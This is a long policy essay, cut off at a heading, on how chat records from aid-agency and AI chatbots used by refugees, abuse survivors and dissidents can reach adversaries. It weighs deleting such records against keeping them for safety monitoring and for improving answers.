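# Chat records of refugees, survivors and dissidents: surveillance, coercion and the case for keeping or deleting them

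## How a chat becomes a record and who can reach it

Aid agencies, helplines and AI companies run chatbots that answer questions about asylum, domestic violence, health and the law. Some users are at risk because a state, an armed group or an abuser would harm them if it learned what they had said. These at-risk users include refugees, survivors of domestic abuse and political dissidents. Each conversation can leave a chat record, which consists of the stored text and the data about it. The chatbot's operator, the organisation that offers it, can use this record to correct a wrong answer or notice somebody in danger. An adversary can use it to coerce a person into paying, confessing, returning home, informing on others or keeping silent.

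Such services already have many users. UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, reached more than 280,000 people in 16 countries over four years through WhatsApp, according to Anand's *Taking innovation global with two-way communications with refugees*. That service mostly gave prepared answers to standard questions. Bots that run on large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, are newer in this field. The International Rescue Committee (IRC), a humanitarian organisation, has piloted AI agents in eight countries, and in some places the agents deal with users directly.

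### One message and its copies

This case is invented, but its technical parts resemble those of working services. Mariam has fled her country and is staying with a cousin in a town across the border. She writes to an aid agency's WhatsApp chatbot, which runs on a commercial AI model. She says the police came for her because her brother writes for a banned newspaper, and that an uncle paid a driver to take her over the river at night. She adds that she is four months pregnant and that her husband, who used to beat her, still has her passport. She asks whether she can apply for asylum without it.

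Mariam's phone holds the first copy. According to WhatsApp's *Privacy Policy* (2026), messages are normally stored on users' devices, and the company deletes them from its own servers after delivery. If she backs up her chats, Apple's or Google's cloud service stores another copy. End-to-end encryption keeps the cloud company from reading the backup, but she has to turn it on herself, following the steps in Meta's *We're Making it Easier to Encrypt Your WhatsApp Chat Backups* (2025).

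WhatsApp also promises its users that nobody else can read their personal messages, but a message to an organisation can pass through the Cloud API, a gateway that Meta, WhatsApp's owner, runs for organisations that write to many people. According to Meta's *Data Privacy & Security*, the message travels encrypted from the phone to the gateway, which decrypts it and forwards it to the organisation. Meta manages the organisation's encryption keys and may store messages in encrypted form for up to 30 days. Mariam's message is therefore readable on a Meta server before it reaches the agency.

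The gateway passes the message to the firms that run the bot. UNHCR says its WhatsApp service in Mexico uses Twilio, whose platform routes the messages, and Ciptex, which maintains the system. Both receive the user's phone number and profile name. Ciptex may also see the messages, including photos and audio. UNHCR promises users that WhatsApp and Twilio will not view the content, although the messages still pass through Twilio's systems.

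The vendor's log is probably the most dangerous copy, because it can hold a user's story alongside their phone number. Alma, a real WhatsApp assistant run by the International Rescue Committee (IRC), closely resembles Mariam's bot. It helps refugees and other newcomers in the United States with documents and benefits but does not give legal advice. Under the IRC's *AI for Life Mapping Assistance “Alma” Data and Privacy Policy* (2025), the phone number identifies the user, and the platform on which the IRC built the bot retains the chat logs, including free text. The IRC filters sensitive details only after they enter the log. Alma also stores details from earlier chats and supplies them to the model in later sessions, so an old disclosure can appear in a new log after the user has forgotten making it.

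Besides the vendor, two more companies handle the chat. A cloud host stores the database, and whether it can read the contents depends on who has the encryption keys. The model provider, whose AI model produces the reply, receives the text of the question. For Alma, the IRC uses OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. By default, OpenAI keeps logs for detecting abuse, which may contain prompts and replies, for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it. Approved customers can get zero data retention, under which the provider does not store prompts and replies after answering. The IRC uses it "where available". The programmer's choice of features also matters, because some OpenAI features save conversations until somebody deletes them and do not qualify for zero retention. A careful operator can leave the phone number out of what it sends to the model, but the provider still receives the details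 in the message itself, such as the brother, the newspaper and the river.

People also make copies of chat records. In Ecuador, Anand writes, UNHCR and its vendor set the system to flag urgent keywords so that staff could intervene for people facing detention or gender-based violence. Intervening usually means opening a case file. In the IFRC's *Chatbots in Humanitarian Contexts* (2023), a study for the international Red Cross and Red Crescent federation, staff describe scanning transcripts to check that people got what they needed and moving information between chats and other data platforms. Each transfer can leave a copy that the chatbot's deletion settings do not affect.

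Operators also have reasons to review chats. Safety monitoring is the automated and human review of conversations to find misuse, crises or model failures. In the IRC's early pilots, the AI's answers met its quality standards only about 75% of the time, so staff had to check them before sending. For Alma, authorised staff and outside contractors can open the logs to judge quality and look for harmful content. If a reviewer exports a sample to score it, that creates another copy. System backups also hold copies. The IRC largely excludes data held only for backup or archiving from users' rights of access and erasure until the data returns to active use.

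An operator can shorten this chain. The Irish aid agency GOAL runs a health chatbot in Sierra Leone under a policy of data minimisation, collecting and keeping only the personal data needed for a stated purpose. Under GOAL's *Privacy Statement for ANCHOR for Mpox in Sierra Leone*, software extracts reported symptoms, rumours and concerns about disease, then immediately deletes the rest of the conversation. GOAL does not link the phone number to the extracts. WhatsApp and Twilio still use the number to deliver messages, which GOAL cannot avoid.

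### The outside of the parcel

The content of a chat is what was said, and its metadata is who wrote, when, from where and on which device or account. *The Humanitarian Metadata Problem* (Pirlot de Corbion, Hosein and colleagues, 2018), a study that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) commissioned from the charity Privacy International, explains the difference with two examples. A post office clerk who never opens a parcel can still read the addresses and the date, and guess from the wrapping and the season that it is a gift. In the second example, which is closer to Mariam's situation, a telephone operator who connects a hospital's emergency room to the president's private line late at night can guess that something serious has happened without listening in.

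The study separates data that people declare, such as a phone number at sign-up, from data that a company infers by watching them, and from data about their interests or intentions. A messaging company can work out from the timing of messages when someone sleeps, their time zone and who their closest friends are. Encryption does little to prevent this, because several parties have to know where a message came from and where it is going in order to deliver it. Metadata is also harder to falsify than speech, since a person may lie about where they are while their phone transmits its location accurately.

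Mariam reveals something about herself just by making contact. WhatsApp collects the time, frequency and duration of a user's activity, including contact with businesses, along with the IP address, phone model and mobile operator. Several late-night exchanges between her number and an asylum helpline reveal most of what she wants to hide. Many countries require people to register SIM cards, so her number may also be linked to her legal name. Pirlot de Corbion and colleagues warn that if an aid programme attracts only members of a persecuted minority, its list of participants becomes an indirect census of that minority. They were writing about cash payments, but the warning applies equally to a chatbot for asylum seekers.

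The 2018 study covers ordinary messaging, where encryption could keep the content of a message hidden until it reached the recipient. A chatbot has to read the message to answer it, and an AI chatbot then passes the content to another company. The study's main advice, to map who has access to which data and for how long, now has to cover message content as well.

### What people tell a chatbot

A registration form limits what an agency learns to a set of details chosen in advance. Mariam's form would have held her name, date of birth, nationality and family details. In her message, she asks one question about a passport but also reveals why she fled, her route, her pregnancy and her plan to claim asylum. The message also exposes her brother, her uncle and the driver, none of whom wrote to the agency.

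People have good reasons to share sensitive information in a chat. Fatoumata, a 28-year-old refugee from Mali, told UNHCR that women are uncomfortable talking about gender-based violence and find it easier to look up where to get help through the messaging service. Practitioners in the IFRC study noticed that users often typed statements into bots designed for questions, and that many bots could not interpret them. A language model can interpret such statements, and users will probably disclose more if it replies with a sympathetic follow-up question.

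Operators cannot do much to stop this. UNHCR asks its users in Mexico not to share personal data unless someone specifically requests it. The IRC warns that messages to it may include ethnic origin, religious beliefs, health information or sexual orientation. Later in the same policy, it declines to offer a right to limit the use of sensitive data because, it says, it does not collect any. Presumably the IRC means that it does not ask for such data, but the log will still contain any that users send.

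Text can also reveal things its writer never stated. A language model can deduce attributes such as age or location from harmless-looking material, which Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, treat as a privacy harm of its own. A dialect word and the name of a market might be enough to identify Mariam's home district. The same ability makes a stolen archive more useful to an adversary, who no longer needs many people to read ten thousand conversations.

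### Routes and adversaries

A record can reach an adversary in six main ways. The first is a legal order. In United States law, a subpoena is a legal demand that usually needs no judge's prior approval, while a warrant needs a judge to find probable cause. A preservation order is a court's order to keep records that would otherwise be deleted. The IRC reserves the right to disclose Alma data "in response to a legal process". UNHCR has legal immunities as a UN body and says its terms do not waive them, but its contractors are private companies, and the immunity may not cover data they hold.

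Theft covers hacking and interception. *Mobile messaging apps* (Marelli, 2024), a chapter of the ICRC's data protection handbook, includes a less obvious variant in which an attacker diverts the text message carrying a login code and opens the account as its owner.

An agency may also agree to share data, so the recipient doesn't need to break in. A host government or partner may receive the data for one purpose and use it for another. Marelli cites a 2015 warning by data protection commissioners that humanitarian organisations without immunities may come under pressure to give up data for migration control or counter-terrorism. UNHCR promises its Mexico users that it will never give their data to the government of their country of origin, but it reserves the right to share data with third parties to prevent imminent death or injury, find missing people or prevent violations of international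 law.

Seizure and infiltration depend on physical or personal access, through a phone at a checkpoint, spyware or a bribed contractor. End-to-end encryption protects a message in transit but not on an unlocked phone, and forensic tools can recover some messages that the owner believed she had deleted. The remaining route is sale. The IRC states that it does not sell personal data, but its policy allows user information to pass to another organisation in a merger, acquisition or bankruptcy.

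| Where a trace remains | What it holds | Likeliest routes to it |
|---|---|---|
| Mariam's phone | Content and metadata | Seizure, forced unlocking, spyware |
| Her cloud backup | Content, locked if she turned encryption on | Her password, legal order |
| Mobile network | Metadata: her location and her use of WhatsApp | Legal order, state control of the operator |
| WhatsApp | Metadata; undelivered messages only in encrypted form | Legal order, theft |
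| Meta's business gateway | Content and metadata, for a limited time | Legal order, theft |
| Routing firm | Metadata; content passes through | Legal order, theft |
| Chatbot vendor and its cloud host | Content beside the phone number | Legal order, theft, infiltration, sale of the firm |
| Model provider | Content; the number only if the operator sends it | Legal order, theft |
| Agency's case file | Content, usually with her name | Agreement, legal order, infiltration |
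| Reviewers' samples | Content, sometimes without names | Infiltration, theft |
| System backups | Whatever the original system held | Legal order, theft |

Which of these copies matters depends on who is looking. Mariam's home state generally cannot serve an order on an agency abroad, so it would have to hack the agency, recruit an insider or ask the host state for help. Marelli lists authorities and armed groups in the country of origin among those who may want to identify refugees to harm them. The host state shelters her and will decide her asylum claim, but it can also issue legal orders to organisations on its territory. It might want to find the driver for a smuggling case, or to compare what she typed that night with what she says at her asylum interview. An armed group that controls a road can simply take the phone. Marelli adds that authorities in some countries treat merely having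 an app such as WhatsApp as a sign of subversion.

Marelli's list covers states, armed groups, other hostile parties and companies, but not abusers. Mariam's husband can read her messages without a court order or a hacker if he knows her passcode or can still log in to a cloud account they once shared. Wiping every server the agency controls would not make her any safer from him, but setting messages to disappear from her phone on a timer might. The timer would give her very little protection against a state that serves the vendor with a legal order.

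There are three main views on what operators should do. One is to keep almost nothing, so that there is no record to seize. Another is to keep records for safety and improvement, because an operator that deletes everything cannot find the wrong answer that sent someone to the wrong border post. The third is to keep records but protect them, either with encryption and strict access rules or by de-identification, which means removing names and other identifiers. Much of the disagreement is about facts. People disagree about whether adversaries have used such conversations, or data from aid agencies, against people, and about how often courts and governments obtain chat records. They also disagree about whether a short retention period (the time before deletion) keeps records out of reach, how easy re-identification (working out whose record it is) would be, and what users lose when a record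 is deleted.

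## The case for keeping almost nothing

People who want operators to keep almost nothing argue that no adversary can seize a record that does not exist. The US National Network to End Domestic Violence (NNEDV) tells the shelters and helplines it advises, "If you don't have it, you can't be compelled to share it." Its *Best Practice Principles for Digital Services* gives the example of an abusive partner's lawyer who persuades a court to order the release of a survivor's file. Such an order reveals little if the programme has kept few records. The ICRC and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital-rights group, give similar advice, although neither goes quite as far.

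### Why security is not enough

The first reason to keep almost nothing is that exposing people's information can do them severe harm. Marelli (2024), in *Basic principles of data protection*, another chapter of the ICRC handbook, describes an organisation that publishes aerial images of people fleeing violence and reveals how many they are. An armed group uses the material to find them and take reprisals. The images contained no names, and a chat record usually reveals far more. The harm is also permanent. A bank can cancel a stolen card number, but nobody can change the fact that Mariam's brother writes for a banned newspaper. In slides for Canadian anti-violence workers, Wong (2026) warns that once identifying information is out, "harm can't be undone".

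Stronger security can protect chat records from theft, but it doesn't stop an official with a valid order from requiring the operator to hand them over. UNHCR can invoke its immunities, but an ordinary charity in Mariam's host country may have no lawful way to refuse.

Orders can also expose people whom nobody suspected. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) describes "reverse" warrants, which require a company to identify everyone who was near a certain place or typed a certain phrase. Police could use one to identify everyone who told an asylum chatbot about crossing a particular river. Google complied with orders for mass location data for years, then changed its systems so that supplying the data became difficult, and perhaps impossible. EFF wants AI companies to minimise what police can obtain, too, but it mainly wants police to get a warrant. It also asks companies to fight bulk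 orders, warn users before complying and publish the number of demands they receive. These measures protect users much less in a country where judges approve whatever the police request.

Risks also change after an agency has collected the data. An American who asked a chatbot about abortion pills in early 2022 left a record that became more dangerous in many states that summer, when the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion. Marelli gives no fixed list of sensitive data for a similar reason, since in some places a list of names alone can expose people to persecution. An agency that keeps a record for five years is trusting every government that might hold power in that time not to misuse it. It is also trusting its suppliers, and Marelli warns in the chapter on messaging apps that messaging companies can drop a security feature or rewrite a policy. The handbook does ask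 organisations to have a plan for evacuating or destroying records in an emergency, but the plan only works if staff have time to carry it out, and an agency that kept no records would not need one.

Once a record has spread, the user can ask the agency to erase its copy, but a right to erasure works only against a holder who cooperates. An armed group that has copied the log will ignore the request. Even reaching all the lawful holders is hard. Marelli writes that removing data from a messaging app may mean negotiating with several companies, some of them vague about what they hold, so an aid organisation may be unable to promise removal.

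Deleting messages sooner reduces how many people's messages a thief can copy at once. UNHCR's WhatsApp service has reached about 70,000 people a year on average. Suppose they arrived evenly and each wrote on a single day. If UNHCR kept every message for a year, a thief who copied the whole log would get messages from about 70,000 people. If it kept them for one day, the thief would get messages from about 190. An infiltrator who read messages as they arrived for a year would see those of all 70,000 either way.

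All four steps concern how bad a leak would be, but not how likely one is. Someone who believes that seizures are rare but that dangerous wrong answers are common could accept every step and still keep the records.

### How victim services do it

The Violence Against Women Act (VAWA) funds US services for survivors of domestic violence, sexual assault and stalking. A service that takes this money may not disclose identifying information about the people it serves, even in encrypted form, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) on the VAWA Confidentiality Provision* (2017). The rule covers all of the service's work, even if the grant pays for only a small part of it. Someone's race or number of children counts as identifying information if it would point to one person, as it might in a village. When police ask whether a certain woman is staying at a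 shelter, staff neither confirm nor deny it. If she is there, they pass the message on to her.

VAWA allows a programme to release information only if the survivor gives written, informed and time-limited consent, or if a statute or a court compels the release. When release is compelled, the programme must try to notify her and take steps to protect her, but it must still hand over the file. Because VAWA does not stop a judge from ordering disclosure, the abuser's lawyer in NNEDV's example can still obtain the records. Some states add a legal privilege for conversations with advocates, the trained staff who support survivors. Where that privilege is missing or a judge overrides it, the best protection an advocate can offer is to have kept few records.

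This explains why victim services delete so quickly. Hotlines do not record phone calls, and NNEDV wants online chats to work the same way. It tells programmes to choose a platform that doesn't store conversations, to turn off any option to save them and to keep chats out of client databases. It also tells them to refuse the data a platform gathers automatically, such as IP address and device type, or to delete it as fast as the system allows. At Vera House, a US victim service, the system deletes a chat when the survivor closes it or after five minutes of silence from her.

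Shelters need some kind of file for people who stay longer. NNEDV's *Why Should We Have Record Retention and Deletion Policies?* recommends recording an age range instead of a date of birth and leaving out long accounts of conversations. Staff can purge the details every three months or when the survivor leaves, and may then need only a note that the programme served her. NNEDV also warns that staff who trust an old file may act on facts that are no longer true, because a survivor's circumstances change quickly, often as she reacts to what the abuser does.

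The advice on AI is even stricter. NNEDV's *Artificial Intelligence & Victim Services* tells advocates to put no identifying or case-specific details into an AI tool unless the tool can demonstrably guarantee that it retains nothing and gives no third party access. NNEDV concludes that no popular chatbot meets the confidentiality requirements, and it cites a court order that made OpenAI preserve even chats that users had deleted. Taken literally, this advice rules out Mariam's bot, because an outside company has to process her message to answer it, even under zero data retention.

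An agency that refuses to run a chatbot creates no chat records of its own, but what survivors would have told it may end up in a company's records instead. NNEDV's *New OpenAI Court Order Raises Serious Concerns About AI Privacy and Safety* acknowledges that survivors already turn to general chatbots for help with legal remedies, housing and safety planning.

### Minimisation, step by step

In practice, data minimisation is a procedure that an agency can carry out before it launches a service.

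The agency first states its purpose. "Explain how to apply for asylum in this country" is narrow enough to exclude most personal details, while "support refugees" would justify collecting almost anything. Marelli wants purposes to be specific and explicit at the time of collection, but in the messaging chapter accepts "general humanitarian assistance and protection" as sufficient, because one chat can raise many issues. That is realistic, but it weakens every later step, since the agency needs a definite task to judge which details are unnecessary.

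The agency then lists the data it needs for that purpose, separating what Marelli calls "nice to know" from "necessary to know". Some humanitarian surveys have several hundred fields that may never be used.

Each item on the list gets a date or event that triggers its deletion. If staff can't tell in advance how long they will need something, Marelli advises setting an initial period, reviewing the data when that period ends and renewing only for a limited time. In the review, staff check whether the agency has achieved the data's purpose, whether it still could, and whether the person's circumstances have made the record obsolete. Deletion has to cover backups and contractors' copies, so the contracts need the same deadlines. Ordinary erasure functions can leave traces that technical staff have to remove.

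Finally, the agency asks what would happen to people if an adversary got the data that remains on the list. If the danger is too great, it doesn't collect the data. The ICRC handbook advises organisations to consider this option when a law could force them to hand over information that would expose people to persecution. Marelli's messaging chapter describes an organisation that set a similar limit. Before South Africa's 2016 municipal elections, the Africa's Voices Foundation surveyed young people about voting and demographics, partly through WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger. It obtained consent and stored the answers securely, but it could not control what the platforms did with them. Afterwards it decided not to run a similar project again unless it first understood the privacy risks.

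The table applies the procedure to an asylum-information chatbot like Mariam's. The time limits are examples, and a chat counts as closed 24 hours after the user's last message.

| Data | What the bot needs it for | Deletion trigger | Risk and decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number | Delivering the reply | Chat closes | Ties a person to an asylum question; keep only during the chat |
| WhatsApp profile name | Nothing | On arrival | Discard |
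| Language and current country | Choosing the right rules and wording | Chat closes | Low without the phone number; collect |
| Nationality | The few answers that depend on it | Bot has answered | Singles out people who fled a particular state; ask only when the answer depends on it |
| Text of the question | Producing the answer | Chat closes | Could contain anything; do not copy it to other systems |
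| Reasons for fleeing, route, names of helpers | Nothing, though a lawyer will need the reasons later | On arrival, where software can recognise them | Prosecution or reprisals; do not ask, and warn users not to volunteer them |
| Request for a lawyer to call | Phone number, language and a safe time | Lawyer reaches the user, or seven days pass | Creates a list of asylum seekers; collect only at the user's request |
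| Count of questions by topic | Showing what people ask about | Yearly review | Rare topics may point to one person; merge them |

The bot can answer Mariam using only the country she is in and the fact that she has no passport, but everything else she wrote also stays in the log until the chat closes. The procedure suits a registration form better than a chat, where the software may not identify "my cousin's friend with the boat" as a smuggler. An operator could replace free text with buttons. This would keep the brother and the driver out of the log, but the buttons might not cover Mariam's situation, in which her husband has her passport.

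The 24-hour limit is also a compromise. Vera House's five-minute limit would leave a much smaller log, but a refugee with a weak signal would keep losing the conversation halfway through.

### UNHCR's notice in Nigeria

UNHCR runs a WhatsApp service in Nigeria with the same two contractors as in Mexico, Twilio and Ciptex. Its privacy notice passes several of these tests. UNHCR states what it uses the data for, lists each item of data with its recipients, rules out commercial use and sets a time limit. A user can also send "Delete" to have her messages removed from the platform, which may take up to ten days.

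UNHCR stores all data, from the profile name to a voice message about an attack, for up to 365 days after the user's last contact with the service. That is far longer than anyone needs to answer a question about office hours, though it may be too short for somebody whose asylum case takes years. Each new message also restarts the 365 days, so a woman who writes every few months for three years could have three years of messages on file. The people who need the most help will probably build up the longest records.

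The bot does not need some of the listed data to answer users. WhatsApp and Twilio automatically receive the user's IP address, her device's MAC address and its IMEI, a number that identifies the handset. Changing the SIM card does not change the IMEI, so a refugee who buys a new SIM to avoid being traced may still be recognisable by her phone. If the contractors' systems require these identifiers, UNHCR may have no control over their collection. It would then have to decide, as the last step of the procedure, whether the channel is safe enough to use.

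In its notice, UNHCR promises that it will "under no circumstances" give personal data to the user's home government or to any third party except its technology partners. But the notice also allows UNHCR to pass data to partner organisations that follow up a case, after telling the user and letting her opt out. It keeps the same three exceptions as in Mexico, for threats to life, missing people and violations of international law, and requires only a good-faith belief that sharing is necessary. Each exception has a humane purpose, but a frightened person who reads only the promise will think she has more protection than she does.

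The promise also singles out the home government, which suits a Cameroonian who has fled to Nigeria better than it suits a Nigerian displaced within Nigeria. UNHCR's mandate covers internally displaced people, who still live under their home government. The three exceptions do not rule out a Nigerian authority as the third party.

### When people need the record

Deletion can hurt the people it is meant to protect, and some of the best evidence comes from the guidance that recommends it. One hotline told the National Network to End Domestic Violence (NNEDV) that a phone call takes about ten minutes and a chat about an hour. An advocate's shift may end before the chat does, and a survivor who texts may come back days later expecting the same person to remember her. If the system has erased the conversation, she has to start again. Hotlines also report that people disclose abuse more often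 in writing and in more graphic detail, so starting again can mean describing an assault for another hour.

Marelli recognises a similar problem in emergencies. Staff may not be able to find a displaced person again, which can justify collecting more at the first meeting than the immediate task requires. The handbook recommends collecting broadly for a limited time and then cutting back. For example, an agency that gathered health details because it feared an outbreak may have to delete them once the danger has passed.

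NNEDV's main tool for continuity is a code word that the survivor and her advocate agree on and change regularly. It lets a returning survivor prove who she is without an account and makes it harder for the abuser to impersonate her. It doesn't recover what she said last time, so somebody still has to remember that or keep a short note. The Justice Department suggests a way to avoid passing on a file when a survivor calls a hotline and can't sign a written release. She can stay on the line while the advocate contacts another service, then speak for herself. She controls what the other service hears, but she has to tell her story again.

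A chatbot could spare her that by writing a half-page summary at the end of a chat, sending it to her and erasing its own text, so that she held the only copy. She could show the summary to a lawyer or a new adviser, and a court order to the agency would produce nothing. This is a good arrangement for a refugee whose adversary is a government with power over the agency, but it could be the worst one for Mariam, whose husband may be able to read her messages, because it puts everything that matters in one short document on her phone. NNEDV urges programmes to help survivors keep less on their devices. She might do better to have the agency send the summary to a lawyer and keep no copy, although the lawyer would then hold a record.

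Keeping almost nothing is harder to justify when survivors send evidence of abuse. NNEDV tells programmes to discourage survivors from sending photos, videos or recordings of abuse and to delete any that arrive "right away", because a court could make the programme release the files or make an advocate testify. That protects the programme's confidentiality, but it may also destroy the last copy of a photograph that a woman sent because her husband goes through her phone. For security cameras, NNEDV suggests wiping footage after 24 or 48 hours but says a programme might keep a recording of an abuser violating a restraining order. A photograph of an injury can be just as useful in court, so it is hard to see why programmes should always delete it.

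The ICRC handbook puts more weight than NNEDV does on records as proof. Marelli writes that in a war, a humanitarian organisation may be the only outsider present, and its files may later help victims or their descendants prove their identity or claim reparations. The difference probably reflects where each organisation works. A survivor in an American city can often get a police report or a hospital record, while a refugee may come from a town where nobody else kept records.

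Supporters of deletion can answer that a chat log is a poor place to keep evidence. People type in a hurry and get dates wrong, and an asylum officer could use a careless message to challenge a more considered statement made later. Marelli counts documenting violations as a legitimate purpose of its own. An agency can therefore take a proper statement from someone who wants one, store it apart from the chatbot and set a separate retention period. This follows the minimisation procedure, but it requires trained staff, which an agency that put a bot on WhatsApp because it was short-staffed may not have.

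NNEDV also advises programmes to let survivors review their records regularly and say what they want removed or kept. This works well when a survivor is free to answer. Marelli says an organisation that suspects someone is being pressured to request erasure may refuse if deletion would leave her unprotected or destroy the documentation of a violation. Marelli also wants staff to check the identity of anyone who requests erasure. In UNHCR's Nigerian service, users request deletion by sending a single word from their phone, so a husband who has taken his wife's phone can send the request himself.

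## The case for keeping records for safety and improvement

Suppose the agency's chatbot tells Mariam that she cannot apply for asylum without a passport. In most countries that is wrong, but she has no way of knowing, so she doesn't apply or complain. If the agency deletes the chat the next day, its staff may never learn about the mistake, and another woman whose husband has taken her passport may get the same answer. AI companies, crisis lines and many researchers want to keep records because of failures like this.

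### From a flag to a phone call

The large AI companies already monitor conversations for safety, beginning with software. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, automated tools check users' prompts and uploads and the model's replies. Many are classifiers, models that sort text into categories such as "threat" or "possible suicidal intent". Others compare an image's digital fingerprint with those of known child abuse images. Anthropic uses versions of its chatbot Claude as classifiers and can run several at once, each for a different kind of harm, according to its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025).

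When a chat is flagged, Anthropic can immediately add instructions that steer Claude's next reply, or stop the reply. When its classifier detects possible suicidal thoughts, Anthropic displays a banner with helplines from a network that covers more than 170 countries. None of this requires keeping a record after the chat ends, so the argument for keeping records has to rest on the later steps.

According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff then review the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any relevant pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. They decide whether the user has broken the rules or might commit violence, and whether to investigate further or dismiss the case. They need the context because classifiers make mistakes. If a refugee describes a beating, names the officer responsible and says she hopes he dies, a classifier may flag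 her as someone planning an attack. A reviewer who can read her previous ten messages will probably recognise that she is a victim. But those messages would also identify her to any of the officer's colleagues who obtained them.

False alarms are common when the danger is rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users, or 1,500 in every million, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. A hypothetical classifier that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag 1,350 people who showed those signs and nearly 10,000 who didn't. If staff reviewed every flag, almost nine in ten of the people whose messages they opened would have been flagged wrongly. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases.

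If reviewers find a violation, OpenAI responds with measures such as warnings, restrictions or termination of the account, and users can appeal by email (*Transparency & content moderation*, 2026). For violence, OpenAI may also ban the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. A mistaken ban would badly hurt a refugee who relies on a chatbot to translate letters from the immigration office, and she would struggle to contest it if the company had already deleted the conversation.

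The most serious cases go to investigators, who assess the risk against structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user has not named a target, a weapon or a time. Constantin reported in *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026) that OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI treats self-harm differently. As of August 2025, it did not automatically refer such cases to the police, according to CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*. ChatGPT gives these users crisis lines instead. Since May 2026, adults have also been able to nominate a friend or relative whom the company may alert after software and trained reviewers detect a serious concern (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026).

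These last steps work only if the police and the family are safe to call. A woman may have named her husband as her contact before he became violent, and a dissident may be hiding from the police. An aid agency could send alerts to a caseworker or a shelter instead, but it would have to organise this itself. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) notes that the company gives developers moderation tools, but the agency would still have to find someone who can read flagged messages in languages such as Tigrinya, even at night.

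Some dangers become visible only across several conversations. A man might write on Monday that he can't go on, then open a new chat on Thursday and ask an ordinary-looking question about medicines. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that the company keeps for a limited time and uses only for serious concerns. In tests that spanned several conversations, ChatGPT's safe-response performance improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI designed the test conversations to resemble high-risk situations, so the gains with real users could differ. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes. They reveal less than a full transcript, but an abusive husband seeking custody would still want a one-line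 note that his wife was suicidal in March.

Persecutors can use chatbots too. An official who wants fifty threatening letters to exiles might make each request look harmless. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for patterns in an account, which helps it detect influence operations that no single message would reveal. A company that deleted all records immediately would protect the exiles' conversations but lose much of its ability to detect the official.

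### How old conversations improve new answers

Improvement mostly helps people who write later, whereas monitoring may help the person writing now. Improvement usually starts with error review, in which staff read a sample of conversations and look for bad answers. Error review matters a great deal for aid agencies, given how many substandard answers the IRC's early pilots produced. Suppose a reviewer at Mariam's agency reads 200 chats about asylum and finds that in 30 of them the bot answered as if the user had a passport. She can correct the guidance the bot draws on, then write test questions about missing, expired and confiscated passports.

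Those questions form an evaluation set, a fixed collection of cases that developers use to test each new version of a model. OpenAI built its recent mental health sets around cases where its existing models fell short, according to its addendum on GPT-5. In its wider procedure, OpenAI maps possible harms and measures them, partly with data from real conversations. Clinicians check the definitions, and OpenAI then retrains the model and measures again. The company estimates that this reduced undesired responses by 65–80% across several mental health areas. Those figures come from real traffic, so OpenAI had to examine some users' conversations to produce them.

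It is less clear how much of the improvement depended on the records. More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI, some by writing ideal answers, and the company could have paid them to invent the conversations too. OpenAI also judged the results largely by its own definition of a good response. Psychiatrists and psychologists who compared more than 1,800 answers did find 39–52% fewer undesirable ones from the newer model than from GPT-4o, but they agreed with each other on what counted as undesirable only 71–77% of the time.

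Anthropic's tests from December 2025 give better evidence for using real conversations. When researchers gave the models single invented messages that clearly indicated a risk of suicide or self-harm, Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately 97.2% of the time and its successor, Opus 4.5, 98.6%. Anthropic then took real conversations that older models had sometimes handled badly and had both models continue them from the middle. Opus 4.5 recovered 91% of the time and Opus 4.1 only 36%, a large difference that had not shown up with the invented messages. Some of that difference came from conversation length, because Opus 4.5 also scored higher, 86% to 56%, on a test that ran scenarios over several turns. The real conversations were ones that users had submitted through a feedback button, so Anthropic did not need everyone's chats for this test.

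Developers can also use chat records for fine-tuning, in which they train a finished model on additional examples or adjust the scoring system that rewards good answers during training. Anthropic says it can change that scoring when its monitoring identifies harmful replies. Fine-tuning is the riskiest way to reuse a record, because a model can memorise text and repeat it to strangers. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026) cites Lee Luda, a Korean chatbot accused of leaking addresses and bank details from the private messages in its training data. Deleting the original chat does not remove what a model has already learned from it.

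Each use requires a different amount of data, and none of them requires the whole log for good.

| Use | What the operator has to keep | What it can discard |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis banner | Nothing after the chat | Everything |
| Human review of a flag | The flagged chat and enough context to judge it | Chats that no one flagged |
| Appeal against a ban | The disputed messages | The rest of the account's history |
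| Patterns across chats | Short notes on warning signs, linked to an account | Most of the text |
| Error review | A sample of questions and answers | Phone numbers and names |
| Evaluation set | Selected cases, which staff can rewrite | The real people and places |
| Fine-tuning | Examples of good and bad answers | Any detail that the lesson does not depend on |

Records are especially valuable in languages with little training data. Models learn mostly from written text, and the internet has far more English than Tigrinya or Rohingya. Refugees may also spell by ear, mix two languages in a sentence or type their own language in Latin letters. An agency's log may be one of the few written records of how speakers of these languages ask about asylum.

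Patterns of error also take longer to find in languages with few chats. Suppose an agency receives 50,000 chats a year in Arabic and 400 in Tigrinya, and the bot gives a dangerous answer in 2% of the chats in each language. A reviewer who read every chat on the day it arrived would find about three dangerous answers a day in Arabic, but only one every six or seven weeks in Tigrinya. If the agency deleted each chat overnight, she might never realise that the Tigrinya errors had a common cause. She could solve this by saving only the dangerous answers and changing the personal details. Even then, in a town with four Tigrinya speakers, the language alone could identify someone.

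### Who is missing from the data

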